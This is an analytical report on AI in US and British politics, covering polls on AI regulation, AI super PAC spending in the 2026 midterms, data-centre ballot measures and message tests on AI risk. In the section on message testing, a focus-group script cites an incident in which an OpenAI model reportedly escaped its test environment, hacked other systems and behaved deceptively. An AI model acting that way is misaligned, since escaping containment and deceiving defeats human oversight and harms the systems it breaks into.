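There is less evidence outside the United States that views on AI rules follow political lines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Left-right ideology did not predict how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Ideology did not shape those choices either.

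This is good evidence that AI regulation isn't inherently a left-wing cause, but weaker evidence about Americans, who made up only about a seventh of the sample. The analysis adjusted for each country's average support for regulation, but estimated a single effect of ideology across all seven countries. If conservatives were less supportive in the United States and more supportive elsewhere, these differences could cancel out. Ideology is also different from party. An American conservative who dislikes both AI companies and Trump might answer very differently from one who follows the president's lead.

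An earlier study of the United States and Canada found a closer link between AI and party politics. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 people about AI's effects on prices, wages, jobs and workers' skills, then sorted them into four groups by their answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the groups as "complementers", who think AI will help workers do their jobs; "substituters", who think it will replace workers; "skeptics", who doubt that it will do much; and "uncertains". People's beliefs about AI predicted which policies they supported and how they voted, and the researchers concluded that these beliefs already divided voters along existing party lines.

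Both studies can be right, because people may agree that AI needs rules while disagreeing about who will gain from it. The results of the American and Canadian study also don't split neatly into left and right. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which sound like left-wing policies, but also restrictions on immigration, so a politician of either party could appeal to them. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, cautions that the study captured a single moment and that attitudes could change. The data are from November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party, so the pattern may look different now.

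### Whether people identify with "AI safety"

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they think of themselves as supporters of AI safety, or how they feel about those who do. Annenberg's two surveys covered AI use, regulation, data centres, job worries and AI's expected effects in 13 areas, but not identity. So there is no direct evidence on two parts of the test for a political identity, which are whether people identify with their own side and whether they dislike the other. The party gaps in the polls are evidence only of sorting.

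Ratings of AI companies are a rough substitute for direct evidence of how voters divide over AI risk. The Axios Harris poll ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, May 2026). Anthropic, included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of only one point. If ordinary Republicans shared the White House's view of Anthropic as part of the "resistance", its score among them should have been much lower. But several other AI companies had become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, so Anthropic's small gap could also mean that it missed out on that goodwill.

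Opinions on AI are also less settled than we would expect from a strong identity. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody's position relative to the others had changed. For local data centres it was 0.55. Some of that movement is ordinary survey noise, and some reflects rising opposition to data centres, but many people were evidently still making up their minds.

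Better evidence on whether voters are dividing by party may be coming. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no existing dataset follows beliefs about AI's effects at work over time, and Magistro plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. Her questions are about jobs, wages and prices. She could add one or two from the Brexit study, adapted to measure whether people feel insulted when someone criticises AI safety campaigners, or would mind their child marrying a campaigner.

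## What the 2026 US elections showed

The 2026 elections were the first in which AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars, so they offer some evidence on whether worry about AI changes how people vote. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, most candidates the AI industry backed in close races lost, and dozens of towns voted against data centres. But the most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in June in which both leading candidates wanted to regulate the industry.

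### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman from Manhattan, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the super PAC Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to keep him out of Congress because of the law.

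The group spent about $8 million against Bores. Its best-known advertisements were about immigration and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration agency ICE uses, although a Palantir co-founder was among the group's backers. Avoiding AI was normal at that stage, and a committee could help elect a friendly member of Congress without telling voters why it supported the candidate. In February, Political Bytes (2026) reported that the rival AI committees active in Texas, North Carolina and New York were advertising on subjects such as immigration and health care and rarely mentioned the technology. In Illinois, advertisements praised Democratic candidates for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

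Pro-safety committees spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the committees' total at $19 million. Public First spent about $12 million of that according to Politico, or about $15 million according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and allied groups spent the rest.

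Bores came second in a field of five. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39 per cent of the vote and told the AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supported a moratorium on building data centres. By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores but barely mentioned his loss. Its election-night statement did not name him and expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could reasonably argue that the group should have backed Bores, since Lasher might do the industry more harm.

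Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. He also said pressure from his network had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought this was spin. In his view, Public First had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation but couldn't. On the left, a commentary in Common Dreams called the defeat "a rallying cry, not a cautionary tale" and urged Democrats to fight harder.

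Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, made the boldest claim. He told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. That is possible, but some $18 million of advertising also ran in his favour during those months, and little-known candidates tend to rise in a crowded primary once voters start paying attention. The race also drew big money from outside AI. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, so spending for Bores and spending that helped Lasher were roughly equal.

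Because both men had backed the same AI law, the result is very weak evidence about whether supporting such laws wins or loses votes. It is more informative about intimidation. Kovacevich thinks the committees aim much of their spending at other politicians, to show them what happens to people who regulate AI with the industry's approval and to those who do it without. If so, the New York race was a weak warning. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way, and by October it had spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

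Two Republican races in Utah, decided on the same day as the New York primary, had mixed results for candidates who campaigned on AI or data centres. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, won his race for the state senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He had made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money a theme of his campaign. But Karianne Lisonbee lost her challenge to Representative Blake Moore after trying to make a proposed data centre the central issue. Moore hadn't opposed the project and had only asked that local people have a say over water.

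### What the spending totals count

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from under $30 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, over the whole cycle |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' independent expenditures recorded by 6 November |
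| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only |
| $29 million | Groups on the industry's side only, by late October |

The largest figure comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). About $170 million of it was cryptocurrency money, and the rest is close to the $79 million that Stan takes from White's tracker. Gage's figure of $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker. It includes $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist committees, so by this count people who wanted to regulate the industry outspent it. Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone.

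These figures are not fully consistent. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million in mid-October, slightly more than Transformer's tracker later showed for the industry's whole side. One total probably includes payments that the other leaves out. None of the totals includes spending by nonprofits that can keep their donors secret, or money that groups raised but never spent. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million in the bank.

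Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups aligned with the Democratic Party spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. That is more than any of the specialist AI committees spent, so anyone who credits those committees with turning voters against AI has to explain why their smaller sums mattered more.

### Who won in November

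Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won. Gage's guide gives the results in the races that attracted most attention:

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All lost |
| Public First, Democratic arm | Backed Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All won |
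| Public First, Republican arm | Backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

The populists' 11 defeated targets include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both of their committees opposed him, so the total is 10 people. A third pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

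Leading the Future's record looked much better before November. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of its 28 candidates had won and only one had lost. White explains that committees build up such records by backing favourites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing favourites also earns gratitude from future members of Congress. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

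Even the claim that Leading the Future, the industry's network, lost every competitive race depends on which races count as competitive. In Florida's 25th District it supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by the safety side's network, Public First.

Party explains nearly all of these results. Gage names the outcome of 23 general-election races, including two for safe Democratic seats in California. The Republican lost in 20 of the other 21. The exception was Ricketts, whose opponent was an independent. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million on Ricketts's side, so his win is weak evidence that Public First's help made a difference. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, although it called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

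The two California races are more interesting because the national swing can't explain their results. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez, the Democrat on Guardrails Alliance's list, lost to a challenger from his left. In San Francisco, Wiener won the seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He had written California's first attempt at a safety law for advanced AI, and a super PAC backing him received $3 million from Public First in October alone. But these are only two races, and both men had long records on subjects other than AI.

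Newsweek tried another approach and checked the AI records of incumbents who lost. It had scored every member of Congress from 1, for a sceptic, to 5, for a "booster", and it found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. That sounds damning, but Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If it was also close to 87 per cent, then being a booster made no difference. (For the Senate, Newsweek describes two boosters among five defeated Republicans as 60 per cent. It is 40.)

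### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters passed 27 measures restricting or condemning data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The opponents' one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two defeats for the opponents, but Mills's breakdown accounts for all 41 measures.

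The measures were spread across ten states, and almost half were in Ohio. Some were reactions to a particular project, while others were more general. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and those in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data-centre companies that sought tax breaks.

These votes are the best evidence from November that hostility to the AI industry crosses party lines. A ballot measure usually has no party label, so a Republican can vote against a data centre without helping a Democrat. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in how people voted on the measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, most Republicans who voted opposed a new data centre in their area, and that they mostly voted for Republican candidates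 anyway.

The places that voted were not typical, because a question rarely reaches a local ballot unless someone there is already angry. Most of the opponents' reasons, such as electricity bills and water, had little to do with AI safety. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, some participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. When he explained that data centres also run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those already seemed to be working fine. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, which may be true but can't be inferred from a vote to protect the local water supply.

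Several commentators thought the measures explained the whole election. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, saw voters fighting back against tech oligarchs, and Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, saw them rejecting Silicon Valley's entire worldview. But if Persily is right that Republican towns opposed data centres as firmly as Democratic ones did and still elected Republicans, the measures can't explain why Democrats won.

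### What the 56 per cent means

NBC's exit poll figure of 56 per cent for AI and data centres seems to clash with other polls from the same weeks. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two of them, Reason cites a third, and Buchanan described his own firm's result at a Newsweek event.

| Poll | What people were choosing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
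| NBC News, October | AI data centres as the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI as the country's most important problem | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centres as the issue deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |

All five can be right, because only the exit poll let people choose as many issues as they liked. A voter who cared a great deal about prices, corruption, immigration and data centres would count towards the exit poll's 56 per cent but appear only under "the economy" in the others.

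The low figures may also understate anger about AI because people express some of it in other terms. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, and people with that worry may well name the cost of living instead of AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard little anger at any one thing AI had done. People told him they felt the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control.

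Hashim and colleagues add that small groups can decide elections. Gun safety and abortion were never among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote only on those issues have swung close races. If one voter in a hundred switches from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the candidates moves by two points. But none of these polls measures how many voters switch. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres might call them a crucial factor in her vote even though she would have voted for her party anyway.

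Polling by an interested group suggests that Democrats gained an advantage on AI data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a survey for the campaign group Climate Power put the party 21 points ahead on the issue among voters in battleground areas. That would be a big change from the near tie on AI in earlier national polls, but data centres are a narrower subject, and voters in a landslide may prefer the winning party on most issues.

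### Separating the money from the national tide

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so almost any list of Republican targets would have included many candidates who lost. The committees that attacked the AI industry's allies had mainly targeted Republicans. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by late October AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

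A better test would compare changes in the vote. Suppose a committee ran advertisements about AI against Republicans in ten districts. An analyst finds ten more districts where no AI committee spent anything, with the same margin in the last election, the same kinds of voters and about the same amount of other campaign spending.

| | Average Republican margin in 2024 | Average Republican margin in 2026 | Swing to Democrats |
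|---|---|---|---|
| Ten districts with AI advertisements | +4 | −6 | 10 points |
| Ten similar districts without them | +4 | −4 | 8 points |

The committee could truthfully announce that it had won ten out of ten, but Republicans would have lost most or all of the other ten districts too. The national swing accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and the advertisements account for at most 2.

Even those 2 points might be luck, because swings vary from one district to the next with scandals, weak candidates and local news. If swings typically differ from the average by about 4 points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of less than 3.5 points could easily arise by chance. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates in only eight House districts between them, which makes a modest effect very hard to detect.

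Committees also choose their races, often with private polling, and may pick Republicans who are already losing support. More districts would not solve this problem, so the analyst would need to check that the two groups of districts were following the same trend before the advertisements began. Even if the advertisements had an effect, AI might not be the cause, because an advertisement about tax breaks for a data centre is also an attack on corruption and high prices. To isolate the effect of AI, the analyst would also need a third group of districts, where a committee spent the same amount on another subject.

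Reason reports a cruder comparison, published after the election and based on advertising data, in which Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The comparison was unadjusted, so those candidates may have been running in harder districts. Reason suggests that the issue still mattered, but that Democrats struggled to stand out on it once candidates in both parties had turned against data centres. There is some support for this in the campaigns of Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, who both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

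### The words candidates used

Few campaigns ran on "AI safety" by name. By the autumn most campaigns had stopped avoiding AI, but they mainly talked about it as a matter of money. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline" and accused of caring more about the president's data centres than about the cost of living. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard lines on data centres in their platforms.

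This language came partly from the party's leadership. American campaigns may not coordinate with super PACs, so party committees post suggested messages on public web pages where outside groups can find them. Hashim and colleagues report that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggestions for almost half of the battleground races, often attacking Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Merchant quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. On the Republican side, a super PAC that supports Trump attacked Democrats over their ties to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

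Few campaigns warned about losing control of AI. One campaign advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI "the existential crisis of our time" three weeks before the election. He wanted to ban superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He won, so a candidate can give such a warning and still win, even in a swing state. But the warning was one part of a broad progressive platform, and Republicans were also losing Senate seats in states where nobody mentioned superintelligence.

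The winners agreed on very little beyond the general complaint. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes platforms ranging from new privacy laws to elaborate taxes on AI. Progressives favour moratoriums and protections for workers, while more business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements that make data centres benefit their neighbours. A smaller group has adopted the safety lobby's proposals, such as independent audits of the most advanced models and limits on chip exports. Voters who had heard mostly about electricity bills and tax breaks gave these members no clear mandate on audits.

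## Which messages about AI risk win support

Candidates who attacked the AI industry in 2026 mostly talked about electricity bills and tax breaks, and few warned about losing control of AI. Message tests suggest they chose well. When Americans and Britons compare warnings about AI, they tend to put jobs, children or the environment near the top and human extinction at the bottom. Yet most people also say they are worried about losing control of AI when a pollster asks about that alone, and reading about catastrophe does change what people believe. These results are compatible because the first measures how people rank warnings, the second whether a particular risk worries them, and the third whether reading about a risk changes their beliefs.

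### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues, contains the most detailed American ranking. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They kept the messages about the same length and included three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

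Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, and the three messages about children had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages on the other three themes, and existential risk ranked last.

The mental health theme's average was lowered by one message, in which someone found AI "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average would have been about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly judged sentence can lower a whole theme's average, and this could also have happened with existential risk.

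Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. That is slightly better than the paper's summary suggests, which describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Jobs may be a weaker campaign issue than their top ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

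Trippenbach and his colleagues work on public mobilization, and their paper argues that AI safety needs more of it. They also take extinction seriously and expected readers in the AI safety community to find the result counterintuitive, so they can't simply have found that the warning they favour works best. But the result supports their recommended strategy of starting with harms close to home and using public pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophes. For example, outrage over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, though they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

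### How the scoring works

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This avoids the problem that many people give everything a high mark in ordinary ratings.

Each message appeared about 3,540 times in the survey. Suppose people picked an invented message about jobs as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times. The simplest score is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of appearances:

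(1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540 = 0.20

A message would score +1 if everyone who saw it picked it as the most compelling, and −1 if everyone picked it as the least. If people chose at random, each message would get a quarter of the "most" votes and a quarter of the "least" votes in the questions where it appeared, so it would score about zero.

Every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. If some messages score above zero, others must score below it, even if people like all of them. Each message's score also depends on which others are tested with it. Seismic had no environmental theme, and three strong messages about data centres would have pushed the others down.

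### How a message can rank last and still have majority support

In a hypothetical survey, 100 people see four messages about AI risk, covering jobs, children, weapons and extinction. If all 100 find the other three messages more pressing, the extinction message gets every "least compelling" vote and scores −1, the lowest possible score, even if 70 of them agree that AI could cause human extinction.

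Real surveys seem to show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and his colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which offered a choice between no regulation and required safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control, 78 per cent chose the safeguards.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had warned against pre-emption, asked almost 6,200 Americans when an AI company should face major fines (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). Seventy per cent of voters said it should if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 per cent supported fines for incorrect help with studying, so people weren't simply agreeing with everything. Harm to a child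 and loss of control drew almost the same support when people did not have to choose between them, though a power cut is far less serious than extinction.

The ranking matters to a candidate with thirty seconds of airtime. A member of Congress who wonders whether voters would object to a rule on loss of control should look at how many people agree with it, because the rule doesn't need to be more popular than a jobs bill.

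### Why extinction might rank low

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. The message test recorded which messages people picked but didn't examine any of these reasons. The paper describes its application of these theories to AI as "inferential".

The first reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they play down or reject the message. The ranking fits this theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction presumably also bring death to mind, yet they ranked above inequality. When focus groups discussed children's safety, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died.

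People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month will be 4,096 times as large after a year, which few people would guess. A scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves may therefore sound absurd. But a message can warn of extinction without mentioning speed, so this bias could explain why only some messages fail. A researcher could test the explanation by teaching half the participants the arithmetic first.

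The third explanation, the self-reference effect, fits the ranking best. People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and many have a job or a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Research on other subjects offers some experimental support. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with a standard story, this made two distant risks feel closer, one involving science funding and the other satellite cybersecurity, each by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. Making a risk feel personal may therefore help, but by very different amounts for different risks.

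A story about a distant catastrophe can be concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. If this result holds up, some extinction messages may rank low because of how campaigners write them, and campaigners can change their writing more easily than they can change people's fear of death.

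### From liking a message to acting on it

Someone who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling may already have worried about jobs for years. To find out whether the message persuades anyone, researchers have to compare people who read it with similar people who didn't.

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in three countries using statements from an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action but not willingness to sign a petition. It also raised the share of people who gave job losses as a reason for action by 12 percentage points, but it did not increase support for policies that protect workers more than the other statements did. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar amounts whichever statement people read, including the optimistic one.

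In the same experiment, almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3 per cent of all participants then signed on the Change.org website. The gap was partly due to the polling company's rules, because participants received the link only at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose a balanced petition and 36 per cent a pessimistic one. Seismic's respondents didn't even have to promise to act, so its ranking is weaker evidence about mobilization than its purpose suggests.

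Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Even if jobs are the best subject for a message about AI, that message may be a poor way to compete with a candidate who blames offshoring.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, tested 3,467 adults in March 2026 and scored their willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though people who anger easily may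 also sign petitions more readily.

Messages about extinction came last in both the American and the British test, which makes that result more convincing. The order at the top is less certain. Messages about jobs won in the United States, where Seismic didn't offer an environmental theme, but came far behind environmental messages in Britain.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. He is more concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever turns it against AI. He thinks one-sided warnings about jobs or the environment could lead to bad laws, much as exaggerated fear held back nuclear power. Ng is right about campaigners who don't believe their own message. A group that fears extinction,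 but runs adverts about data centres' water use only because that polls better, misleads people about what it wants. His objection is weaker against a group that has several real worries and tests which one to mention first.

### Messages that name someone to blame

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did.

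One example script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. It then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. It says opponents "work for the bots". Voters might like most of these promises without any mention of AI, so the script's effect on them doesn't measure the effect of its AI message. The script also contains no rule on dangerous models. A video can be very good at winning votes for Democrats and do nothing for AI safety, or even harm it if Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic issue.

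Messages that named a culprit also did best in British research, though it tested them differently. Diffusion's *UK Compass* draws on focus groups and a YouGov survey in December 2025, with a weighted sample of 2,774 adults. It included a dial test, in which people continuously rate a message from 0 to 100 as they hear it. Of five policy messages, the highest-scoring all said who was to blame, what harm would follow and how to fix it. Hopeful messages that didn't say who would keep their promises did well at first, but on reflection people rated them much lower and divided along party lines.

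The research also compared ways of describing AI regulation. Describing it as reining in the power of tech billionaires was the only approach that appealed to both the Greens on the left and Reform UK on the right, and most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This supports the AI populists' belief that anger at owners can cross party lines. But a pro-business message is fairly easy to beat, and the five messages differed in many ways, so the research can't show that the best ones worked because they named an actor.

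The British public also uses different language for AI than its politicians do. Asked to describe it, people talked about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. Politicians and other elites most often called it a journey or a path forward, a metaphor that made up only 2.3 per cent of the public's descriptions.

Toscano and Stone asked people to judge real statements by five public figures. They removed the speakers' names and randomised the order.

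| Speaker (name hidden) | What the statement says | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral judgement | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

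Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31 per cent) as agreed with him. The Pope's words are hard to oppose, so his lead may be weak evidence of which policies people support. Hawley's attack on the elite won more support than every optimistic statement, but not a majority. None of the five mentioned extinction. The results might also change considerably if people saw the names, since a Democrat who agreed with Hawley's sentence might reconsider after learning he wrote it.

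In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone told each person a candidate's party and one position on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children, particularly among their own party's voters. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. People are bad at predicting their own votes, as the researchers acknowledge, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly sound.

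### Moving from present harms to future ones

Campaigners who care about AI catastrophe can talk about it and jobs in the same message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August in which a single script covered both. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women all responded well to the final version.

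The script began with problems people already knew about, such as job losses, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described an emerging problem, a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. After that, it raised future dangers, including people using AI to cause mass harm or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with specific remedies, including government tests, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and a duty to report incidents.

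In July, the first version of the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in its section on catastrophe. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face incident as its details became public. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they now treated future dangers as plausible. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

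Calling AI dehumanizing worked much better than claiming it makes people dumber, which failed because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular rules. An opposing script that made optimistic claims about health, food and economic growth persuaded few people, and participants rejected its description of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

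Engagious reports no scores or number of participants, and it did not test the script in a different order. Participants might have been just as worried if they had heard about the Hugging Face incident first. Engagious also changed several parts of the script between rounds, so changes other than the incident may explain part of the result. Still, it is plausible that a real event makes a future danger more believable, and a larger experiment could easily test this by telling only half the participants about the incident.

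In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is generally true, campaigners may be able to win support for safety tests without convincing voters that AI could end humanity. They might still need some supporters who believe it could when Congress bargains over a bill, because people who want the tests for other reasons may not notice if legislators remove the parts that deal with loss of control.

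### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Since the 2023 quarrel with AI safety, some AI ethics researchers have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in two of the experiments were American, and those in the third were half American and half British.

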